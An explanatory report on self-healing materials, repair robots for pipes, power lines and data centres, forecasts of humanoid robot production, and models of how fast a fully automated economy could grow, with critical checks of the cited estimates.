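Putting the bacteria in protective carriers can speed up crack repair. *Enhancement of Bacterial Survival and Self-Healing Performance in Mortars* compared cracked mortar samples kept at 30 °C for a week. Cracks closed completely in mortar with bacteria inside hollow alumina spheres, but by only 36 per cent with unprotected bacteria and 9 per cent without bacteria. Some of the improvement came from the spheres, which react with cement to form crystals.

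Real structures are often colder and drier than these samples. Bacteria need water, oxygen and nutrients, according to *Molecular and Biosafety Perspectives of Bacterial Self-Healing Concrete*. *Analysis of the Current State of Research on Bio-Healing Concrete (Bioconcrete)* reports that they work faster under constant water than through wet and dry spells. A closed crack isn't necessarily as strong as the original concrete. The main benefit of closing it is keeping out water that would rust the steel bars inside, and the bacteria can't mend a bar that has already snapped.

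Other materials contain capsules of liquid resin. In 2001, Scott White, Nancy Sottos and colleagues at the University of Illinois made an epoxy plastic of this kind. A crack tore open the capsules, resin flowed into the gap, and a catalyst in the plastic hardened the resin. The plastic recovered up to 75 per cent of its original toughness. But each capsule works only once, so there may be no resin left to fill a second crack in the same place.

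### Robots that mend pipes, power lines and data centres

Robots inspect far more infrastructure than they repair. Besides the underwater robots and power-line drones already in commercial use, Rivière and Denain mention a $29,000 drone that scans the insides of boilers and mine shafts and survives bumping into walls. Fortune (2026) reports that four-legged robots now patrol data centres for AI companies, which helps detect problems but leaves the repairs to others.

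The repair robots already in use mostly work in places that are expensive or dangerous for people to reach. Gas companies in New York and Britain have used CISBOT, which an operator steers through a cast-iron gas main while the gas is still flowing. The robot drills into each joint and injects sealant. These mains often consist of 12-foot (3.7-metre) pipes, so 100 metres contain about 27 joints, and without the robot a crew might have to dig up the street at each leaking one. The Canadian power company Hydro-Québec developed LineScout, a remotely controlled robot that crawls along live high-voltage lines and can tighten bolts and temporarily repair broken strands of wire. People still decide what both robots do.

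Hong and colleagues have built prototype repair robots for data centres that need less human control. One is an arm with a narrow gripper that slides between the cables and pulls out a transceiver without pressing on the fibre. Another detaches the cable from the transceiver, inspects and cleans both, and reconnects them. It inspects eight fibres in less than 30 seconds, faster than a trained technician, and the whole job takes a few minutes. If the parts still look dirty, it requests human help. The researchers think robots could cut repair times from days to minutes, but they don't report how often the prototypes succeed.

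Microsoft has also tested a pair of robot arms on randomly arranged cables. In simulation and on real hardware, one arm moved the cables aside while the other plugged in a transceiver.

Meta is testing robots in working data centres. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes a trial in Iowa in which two robots, each with two arms, have been swapping network cables since June 2025. Other robots restart servers, or pull out components and push them back in. The cable robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Some robots stop work to recharge, and workers have to move some of them between buildings. The inventory robots have greyscale cameras, so they can't tell a green status light from a red one.

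A Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable robot could remove up to 80 per cent of the work in some jobs, but this is a guess about a future system. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". Meta says that it needs more skilled workers and has set up programmes to train thousands of electricians, plumbers and mechanical workers a year.

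### Old equipment and equipment built for robots

Small differences in hardware that technicians hardly notice can make a robot fail. Hong and colleagues found that a large data-centre operator uses tens of transceiver designs. The end that plugs into the switch is standard, but the end a person grips varies in shape, material and stiffness. Some fibres have flat ends, and others are cut at an 8-degree angle. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots aren't equipped for the dense cabling of NVIDIA's GB300 systems, which also gave Foxconn's assembly robots trouble.

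Hong and colleagues recommend making the hardware less varied and easier for robots to grip. They also prefer small, specialised robots to humanoids, because people already struggle to get their hands between the cables and to lift heavy equipment from the top of a rack.

A city can't replace all its old equipment to suit robots. Suppose it has 10,000 water pumps. If they are all identical, one set of training recordings and one stock of spare parts cover all of them. If there are 500 kinds, the average kind has 20 pumps, and robots get far less practice with each. Even pumps of the same kind become different with age, as bolts rust, paint builds up and people make repairs without recording them. A robot that practised on new pumps might identify the right bolt on an old one but be unable to turn it.

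The Hubble Space Telescope had many units designed for astronauts to swap, but in 2009 astronauts also repaired an instrument that was not designed to be opened in space. They had to remove more than 100 small screws. When a bolt on a handrail in front of the instrument would not come out, an astronaut tore the rail off by hand.

Designers of new systems can plan for robots from the start. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes space-based data centres made of standard cartridges that robots can swap. It estimates that a one-megawatt cluster would need about 70 part replacements a year. Making the cluster easy to maintain would add 3 to 7.5 tonnes of hardware, plus 2 to 2.5 tonnes of spares. Upgrading the computers by replacing whole satellites instead of cartridges would require about ten times as much mass.

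These figures are design estimates, since nobody has built such a cluster. At the same rate, a gigawatt of orbital data centres would need 70,000 replacements a year, or one every seven and a half minutes. The study proposes that visiting robotic vehicles replace each cluster's robots when they fail. It lists robots that can recover other robots among the technologies engineers still have to develop.

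### Repairing a million robots

If robots repaired one another, how many would the work occupy? Suppose *N* robots each run for an average of *M* hours between failures, and each repair takes *R* robot-hours. The number of robots busy with repairs at any time is

*N* × *R* / *M*

For a million robots that run around the clock, with two robot-hours per repair, the result depends heavily on how often they fail:

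| Hours between failures | Failures per hour | Robots busy with repairs | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 4% |

Even 4 per cent would be tolerable, but the formula leaves out spare parts, which could be a bigger problem than labour. At one kilogram of parts per repair, a fleet of a million robots would need about 8,800 tonnes of parts a year if each robot failed every 1,000 hours, and 175,000 tonnes if each failed every 50 hours. At 70 kilograms each, the robots would weigh 70,000 tonnes in total, so the less reliable fleet would use two and a half times its own weight in parts every year.

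The formula also assumes that every repair works. If only half of attempts succeed and each attempt takes two hours, the number of repair robots needed doubles, to 4,000 or 80,000. Botched repairs that damage something else would raise that number further.

Repair delays also reduce the share of a fleet that is working. If a broken robot is out of service for 48 hours, perhaps because a part has to arrive, that share is *M* / (*M* + 48), where *M* is the average number of operating hours between failures. The share is 95 per cent if each robot fails every 1,000 hours, but only 51 per cent if it fails every 50.

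Robot makers rarely publish how often their humanoids break down, and no robot has yet shown that it can find and fix another robot's varied faults without human help. If people did the repairs at the same speed, it would take 4.2 technicians, each working 40 hours a week, to cover the 168 hours that each repair robot in the table works. The more reliable fleet would need 8,400 technicians, and the less reliable one 168,000.

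## How fast could people scale up robot production?

If robots able to do most manual work existed tomorrow, a company could copy their software within hours, but people would still have to build every machine. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how long that might take. They assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and mostly set aside the possibility that robots would speed up production by building more robots.

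### Production in 2025

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière think the trend is a weak guide to future production. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. In addition, most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity rather than work, and that demand could run out long before production reaches the millions.

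They trust the quadruped trend more, but its latest figure may be too high. They put the Chinese company Unitree's share of the market at about 40 per cent, or 32,000 robots. But Unitree sold 17,946 quadrupeds in the first nine months of 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, which is a pace of about 24,000 a year. Either its share was closer to 30 per cent or the world total was closer to 60,000.

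The number of robot arms produced depends on what counts as an arm. China alone made 794,781 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2026, 29.1 per cent more than a year earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* (2026). That implies about 616,000 in the same months of 2025, which is more than Epoch's figure for the whole world over the whole year, so the two counts can't cover the same machines. At 29 per cent growth a year, production would double in less than three years instead of eight.

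### When demand suddenly jumps

To estimate how much faster production could grow, Denain and Rivière looked at cases in which a war suddenly raised demand. They compared how much yearly production multiplied before and after:

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
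| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

They conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of quadruped robots, for example, currently grows 2.3-fold a year, so a shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold. Production would then double every five to seven months instead of every ten.

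The range leaves out synthetic rubber, an industry that started from almost nothing and took four years to build. It also leaves out drones, although Denain and Rivière name them as one of the cases behind the range. Ukrainian workshops expanded drone production to more than 2 million a year without purpose-built factories, but the ratio of 1.2 in the table suggests a much smaller acceleration than in the other cases.

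Denain and Rivière imagine that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid production has reached 200,000 a year and its growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months. Three years of faster growth would then bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year. The range is wide because differences in growth compound. Over three years, production would multiply by about 43 if it grew 3.5-fold a year, and by about 166 if it grew 5.5-fold.

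Demand for robots that could replace most manual labour might be far larger than demand for tanks. But wartime governments could order car factories to switch products and promised to buy what they made, and production collapsed as soon as the governments stopped buying.

### Factories and the people in them

The second approach is to count what manufacturers would need. Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more typical there. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.

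Tesla has since provided a test of that last figure. It built its last Model S and Model X cars at Fremont in early May 2026 and announced in October that it had begun producing its Optimus humanoid in the same space, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The conversion took less than six months, including 46 days to clear the old line. Elon Musk expects that reaching the target of 20,000 robots a week will take at least another year, with about 10,000 parts and production details still to sort out, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

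To estimate how much floor space robot production would need, Denain and Rivière used Agility Robotics' factory, RoboFab, which covers 6,500 square metres. It makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year, but the target is 10,000. They assume it could reach 60 per cent of that target, or about one robot a year for each square metre. Making 10 million humanoids a year would then take about 10 million square metres, which they compare to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

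They estimate that 40,000 people could build these factories and that 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, mostly without advanced skills. The number of operators looks too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and with the same number of workers per square metre, the 20 factories would need almost 800,000. Larger factories should need fewer workers per square metre, but they would need less than a sixth as many to match even the upper estimate. The estimate also leaves out workers at the factories' suppliers.

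### Why reducers could run short

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, while a robot's knee needs to move slowly with a lot of torque. A reducer is a set of gears that lowers the speed and raises the torque. If a motor turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute with a torque of 0.5 newton-metres, a 50:1 reducer turns the joint at 60 revolutions a minute with 25 newton-metres, minus losses to friction. A humanoid usually needs 20 to 40 reducers, and they must be precise because any looseness in the gears makes the hand or foot miss its target.

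Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly production of each component by the number in a fairly simple humanoid. Three kinds of reducer gave the lowest limits:

| Reducer | Typical use | Made per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
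| Strain wave | Wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The supply of sensors that measure torque or joint position would run out at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors at about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings would not limit production, since factories already make them in enormous numbers.

The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. It assumes that robot makers get every reducer in the world. If other customers kept half, the limit would be 250,000. But the limit may also be too low, because some companies make their own reducers, which figures for parts suppliers could miss. Unitree, for example, makes its own motors, reducers and hands, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* (2026).

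Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, but their makers don't need the clean rooms that chipmakers do. Denain and Rivière expect existing expansion plans to at least double production by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. They think a demand shock could increase it 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Robots with more dexterous hands would need many more parts. Denain and Rivière estimate that the latest Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and say that such designs could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. In the worst case, if all 100 actuators in a pair of hands used strain wave gears, today's production of those gears would supply only about 107,000 robots a year. Finger gears are also much smaller than those for other joints, so suppliers may need different equipment to make them.

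Robots with simple grippers can already do some precise work, and warehouses may not need anything better. Scaling up production would be easier if simple grippers were enough, but these robots would be less capable than the ones assumed at the outset, which can do most manual jobs.

### What production could reach by 2030

Combining the limits on factories and components, Denain and Rivière estimate the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030, three years after the imagined shock:

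| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible but harder | Near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than those from the wartime comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed production.

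Even at 10 million humanoids a year, building the 0.9 billion or more needed to match the manual labour of a billion people would take at least 90 years, and most would wear out long before the last one was finished.

Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is far more optimistic, arguing that industry could make about a billion humanoids a year within five years by converting car factories. The world makes 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each weigh 135 billion kilograms in total. Using half of that capacity by weight to make 80-kilogram robots would produce about 840 million a year.

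A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* objected that a humanoid has many more motors and joints than a car, and that people would still want cars. The first objection is serious because a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times as many as the world makes now. Car factories could supply buildings, presses and trained workers, but few of the machines that cut precision gears. Todd's calculation is therefore stronger evidence for sufficient metalworking capacity than for finishing the robots in five years.

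### What manufacturers made in 2026

News about humanoid robot production often mixes up capacity, orders, sales targets and deliveries. Capacity is how many robots a factory could make, and orders and sales targets may never become deliveries. A delivered robot may be doing useful work, performing on a stage or sitting in a laboratory.

| What the figure describes | Whose robots | Number |
|---|---|---|
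| Planned capacity | Tesla, Fremont | 1 million a year |
| Planned capacity | Unitree | 75,000 a year |
| Shipment target for 2026 | UBTech's Walker S | 5,000 |
| Total production by September 2026 | AGIBOT | 20,000 |
| Shipments, January to September 2026 | All makers | Over 38,000 |
| Shipments to factories and warehouses, January to June 2026 | All makers | About 4,000 |

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026. Of these, 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehousing. More than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data.

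In the third quarter of 2026, humanoid robot shipments exceeded 16,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Most of the growth came from places such as theme parks and shops, while deployments in factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000. Compared with Epoch's figure of 16,000 for 2025, that would mean doubling about every seven months, only slightly slower than the earlier trend.

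Other counts differ. A second research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The two research firms roughly agree about the largest makers, so the committee probably counts more kinds of machine as humanoids.

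AGIBOT made about 5,000 robots a quarter between December 2025 and September 2026. It had made 5,000 in total by December and 10,000 by March, according to Robotics Press' *AGIBOT Ranks #1 Global Humanoid Shipments 2025*. The total reached 15,000 around June and 20,000 in September. Because the total doubled in the first three months, it can give the false impression that production was speeding up. The market's growth in the third quarter came from other companies. UBTech, for instance, shipped more than 3,000 robots that quarter, up from about 1,000 in the first half of the year, helped by a new series of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions.

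Tesla hasn't said how many robots its new line has made. It plans to keep 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks and collect training data, and to start delivering robots to other companies at the end of 2027, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Its target of a million robots a year would strain suppliers. If Optimus used as many planetary reducers as Epoch's example, meeting that target would take twice as many reducers as the world now produces.

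### Will enough people want them?

Epoch's estimates for 2030 describe how many robots industry could make if demand were almost unlimited. Market forecasters expect far fewer. Smart Analytics Global predicts annual shipments of half a million humanoids by 2030, a third of the lowest figure that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable. JPMorgan expects Unitree to sell 111,000 humanoids in 2028 and to have 21 per cent of the market, according to 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%* (2026). That implies a market of about 530,000 in 2028, two years before Smart Analytics Global expects a similar number. Planned increases in reducer production could meet either forecast.

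Unitree says large-scale commercial adoption is uncertain because robots still have trouble with new tasks, endurance, safety and unpredictable surroundings (The Standard, *What is Unitree*). Research and education brought in 73.6 per cent of its humanoid revenue (eWeek, *Humanoid Robots Go Public*). Chinese regulators have slowed stock-market listings of humanoid makers while they examine whether sales to state-backed projects reflect real demand (Reuters, in The Standard, *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*).

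Demand could also rise gradually, if robots became good enough first for warehouses, then for laundries, and years later for building sites. Suppliers would then have more time to expand, but less reason to risk money on factories 30 times larger than their present ones.

### Magnets and trade rules

Most compact, powerful electric motors contain permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals. China does 91 per cent of rare-earth refining and 94 per cent of magnet production, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Denain and Rivière's table of component limits includes servo motors but not the magnets inside them. Musk has named restrictions on Chinese magnets as one of Optimus's unsolved problems.

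In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Magnet exports fell, and some carmakers outside China had to cut production or close plants, according to Asia Financial's *China Says It'll Approve Rare Earth Licences For ‘Civilian Use’*. China added broader controls that October, then suspended them after talks with the United States. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licence requirement stayed in force when the suspension began, though some large magnet makers have since received general licences that speed up exports.

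Investing News Network's *China Issues First Streamlined Rare Earth Export Licenses* reports that Chinese companies get around the licences by putting magnets into motors before export, because assembled parts don't need a licence. They have also developed magnets without the restricted elements. These magnets work at up to about 150 °C but don't suit every motor. An American robot maker could keep its factory running by buying finished motors, but it would still depend on China.

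The United States has added its own restrictions. Since July 2026, companies have needed special approval to import or sell new models of foreign-made humanoids and quadrupeds. Models approved earlier can stay on the market, and the government has been granting exceptions since September (Mintz, *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics*, 2026). Assembling a robot in America may not be enough to avoid the rule, because the definition of "foreign-produced" also depends on where the parts come from (LexBlog, 2026).

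In October, President Trump declared that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threatened national security, which allows him to impose tariffs. He ordered negotiations first, with a report due in about April 2027. Tariffs on machinery could slow the growth in American robot production that they are meant to encourage, because robot factories would need industrial machinery and the country imports most types of it. The government has tried to avoid this problem for drones. It charges tariffs of up to 100 per cent on some imports, but lets companies building qualifying American drone factories bring in equipment duty-free during construction, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Sets New Drone Section 232 Tariffs* (2026).

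These rules would probably affect where robots are made and used more than how many the world could make. Most humanoid makers, their suppliers and magnet producers are close together in China, which can build factories in less than a year. If trade broke down, China could keep expanding production for its own market, while American companies would have to build up their supplies of motors, magnets and reducers as well as their robot factories.

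## How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

Epoch's estimates of robot production assume that people build and run the factories. If robots did that work too, every new robot would add to the workforce that makes the next ones. According to the industrial explosion hypothesis, automated factories making more automated factories would produce very fast physical growth. In the main published estimates, output doubles about once a year, compared with every few decades now. These estimates all assume that machines can do every job involved.

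### People directed by AI

Forethought expects an industrial explosion to begin later than the rapid improvement of AI software, and to go more slowly because building robots takes far longer than copying software. Physical growth would pass through three stages: people doing manual work under AI direction, robot factories that need no people, and eventually nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things from tiny parts.

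AI direction could start before robots have good hands. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would watch what they do, advise them as they work and coordinate everyone on a project. Forethought multiplies three rough gains:

- Output doubles because average workers come close to the best ones.
- It triples because average firms become as well run as the best ones.
- It doubles again because people whose office work AI has taken over move into manual jobs.

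The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. Its Forethought summary suggests that output could rise this much within a few years.

That estimate is probably too high. Well-run firms tend to attract good workers, so multiplying the gains from better workers and better firms counts some of the advantage twice. Research on American factories links only about a third of the productivity gap between plants to management, research, computing and education. Pricing, location and measurement errors explain much of the rest, and better advice won't change those. In most of the world, manual workers already outnumber office workers, so moving office workers into factories would not double the manual workforce. The time machines can run is also limited. A factory that is open 50 hours a week can extend its hours to at most about 3.4 times that, however good its management.

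### How long would robots take to double their number?

Once robots can do all the manual work, the doubling time of the robot population becomes the better measure of speed. The most recent doubling took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control the machines.

A factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of new equipment a year can pay for a duplicate of itself in a year. In 2022, American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) and added $2.6 trillion of value, which is the worth of its products minus the materials and services used to make them. Dividing the capital by the yearly value added gives 2.1 years, the time manufacturing would take to add as much value as its capital is worth. Forethought prints both dollar figures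 in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio. Its summary table also inverts the fraction, but its text uses it correctly.

This simple division leaves out reinvestment and wear. New equipment can start making more equipment long before the whole stock has doubled. If factories reinvest continuously, capital grows at 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 a year and doubles in (ln 2)/0.48 = 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wears out and needs replacing each year, the growth rate falls to 0.38 and doubling takes 1.8 years.

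Forethought reaches a doubling time of a year or less by assuming that excellent AI management would cut it by a factor of two to four. It also expects the benefit of running day and night to outweigh the cost of replacing human labour. There is little evidence for either adjustment. Another problem is that a good part of manufacturing makes food, medicines and clothes, which can't become factory equipment.

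**What a robot earns.** A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a humanoid would do three times as much work by never going home, and twice as much again because AI would control it as well as the most productive workers control their own bodies. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in

100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years, or five months

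The $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, because manufacturers spread the cost of a building and its machines over many years. If robots have to double their number in *T* years, new factories must pay for themselves in *T* years as well. Suppose that $20,000 of the robot's cost is a factory charge spread over ten years. Then

*T* = (80,000 + 20,000 × 10/*T*) / 240,000

which gives a doubling time of 1.1 years. If the whole $100,000 were factory charges, it would be 2.0 years. Forethought also arrives at one to two years, then reduces this to about one because AI would replace some of the paid human work in making a robot.

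The result depends heavily on the assumption that one robot does the work of six people. One of today's faster robots, running 20 hours a day, would do only about 1.17 times as much work as one person, worth $47,000 a year. It would take more than two years to earn back $100,000, even without the extra cost of new factories.

Forethought gives a robot doubling time of about a year in its main text, but "a few years, rather than months or decades" at the end of its appendix. The longer figure fits the evidence better.

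Forethought also expects growth to speed up as manufacturers learn. In the industries for which it found data, production usually has to double between one and ten times before costs halve, and it guesses one to five times for robots. If the first three doublings take a year each and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, nine doublings would take 5.25 years instead of nine.

### A growth rate from input–output tables

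*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) is by Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. His main data are input–output tables, which are much more detailed than a total for all manufacturing. They record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry holds.

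The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. But a fully automated economy would differ from today's far more than the economy of 1950 differed from that of 1945.

Von Neumann, who also worked on self-reproducing machines, showed how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it does not use up. This is the von Neumann growth rate, *g*. It satisfies

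*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

- *x* is the list of what each industry produces in a year.
- *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, such as the ore and electricity that go into steel.
- *Dx* is what they need to replace worn-out equipment.
- *gKx* is the new equipment they need to grow at rate *g*. The table *K* lists how much equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output.

Nothing goes to households or exports. A small economy with two industries, materials and machines, shows how this works. Suppose each needs the following for every dollar of yearly output:

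| | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machines it must own | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Worn-out machines to replace each year | $0.20 | $0.10 |

Say the economy makes $100 billion of machines a year. The machine industry uses $40 billion of materials, and the materials industry uses a fifth of its own output, so total materials output *m* must satisfy *m* = 0.2*m* + 40, which gives $50 billion. To produce all this, the two industries must own 2 × 50 + 1 × 100 = $200 billion of machines. Replacing worn-out ones takes 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = $20 billion a year. That leaves $80 billion of new machines for expansion, so

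*g* = 80/200 = 0.4 a year

and the economy doubles in (ln 2)/0.4 = 1.7 years.

The result holds only if the economy makes materials and machines in the ratio of one to two. With more materials than that, some would pile up unused. With hundreds of industries, a computer has to find the best mix and the growth rate together. (In matrix terms, 1/*g* is the largest eigenvalue of (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*K*, and *x* is its eigenvector.)

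### About a year, or about two

Binder sets out the full calculation in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Robots and computers replace every worker, but each industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods. The table gives the growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets:

| How intensively plants run | Labour costs nothing | Expected cost of robots and computing | Ten times that cost |
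|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency: round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

These rates compound continuously, so an economy growing at 0.56 is 75 per cent larger after a year. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between emergency use and running without downtime. Calculations for other rich countries give similar results.

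An ordinary economy can't grow like this because it has a limited number of workers, and building many more factories would be pointless without workers to run them. People consume about four-fifths of what the American economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. In the fastest-growing automated economy, construction and machinery would make up 37 per cent of output, compared with 6 per cent today. Making robots would take only 1.4 per cent and running data centres 0.5 per cent.

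The expected cost of labour is based on a $30,000 robot that works around the clock. If its work is worth $30 an hour, the robot does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could do the thinking of about 130 workers, based on a rough estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain.

Both assumptions are optimistic by present standards. A $100,000 robot that works a third as fast as a person costs ten times as much per unit of work as the one in the model, so the last column is a better guide to an economy using robots like today's. The computing estimate is even less certain, since its plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If the requirement were 100 times the central estimate, a server would replace about 1.3 workers, a case the table doesn't cover. Binder claims that a tenfold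 increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his table it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1.

In other respects the rates may be too low. American industry has spent decades replacing expensive workers with machinery. With cheap robot labour, it would often make sense to use many more workers and less equipment, as steel mills did in the 1940s. When Binder's model allows older methods and leaves out features such as offices and driver's cabs, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. This estimate is more speculative, because it mixes production methods from different decades that nobody has combined.

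### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth, with plenty of shops and houses but few machine-tool factories. A simple calculation shows why this might matter less than one would expect. Suppose investors put a share *f* of today's yearly output into a new automated sector that reinvests everything and grows at rate *g*. If a dollar of yearly output takes *v* dollars of equipment, the new sector is as large as today's economy after

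*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gv*/*f*) years

With *g* = 0.6 and *v* = 1.5, this takes about three and a half years if investors put in 13 per cent of output, and just over eleven years if they put in 0.1 per cent. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 roughly triples the time, because the sector soon grows mainly from its own production.

The calculation assumes that investors can turn any part of today's output into factories, which they can't. A haircut or a streamed film is no use to a steel mill. Binder therefore also models the transition industry by industry, using a simplified set of 71. People go on consuming as much as they do today, and a planner directs everything else towards the fastest growth. Machinery and metals double in months because the economy makes so little of them at first. Energy is the slowest important industry, since it is already large and needs a lot of equipment:

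| How intensively plants run | Energy output doubles after | Quadruples after | Reaches eight times after |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Emergency | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These times leave out construction lags, the delay between using materials for a new plant and getting any output from it. They also let the planner invest as much as the economy can absorb. Adding lags and limits on investment to the emergency case changes the time to the first doubling:

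| Share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| At most 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| At most 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

So even under the model's own assumptions, the first doubling would more realistically take four to seven years than two and a half.

Assuming a planner also makes the transition look easier than it would be, because the planner knows exactly how much of everything the economy will need and never builds the wrong factory. Private investors would compete for scarce machine tools while guessing how long the boom would last. Robot production has to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, when precision gears and magnets would be hardest to get. Wartime tank production did grow very fast, but tanks were only one product.

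### Waiting and consuming

Lags continue to slow growth after the transition. If the machines in the two-industry example took half a year to enter service, the growth rate would fall from 0.40 to about 0.33. Machines starting work today would have been made half a year earlier, when the economy was smaller, so manufacturers would always have to build for a larger economy than the present one.

The faster the economy grows, the more a delay costs. At a rate of 0.8 a year, money tied up for two years in an unfinished power station could have quadrupled or more elsewhere, since e^(0.8 × 2) is about 5. A factory doesn't use all its materials on the first day of construction, however, so the average lag is only about half the building time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds this and other complications to the growth rate one at a time:

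| Assumption added | Current use of plants | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers replace all workers | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Mining and fuel need more equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Average lags are one month for equipment and six for structures | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 |

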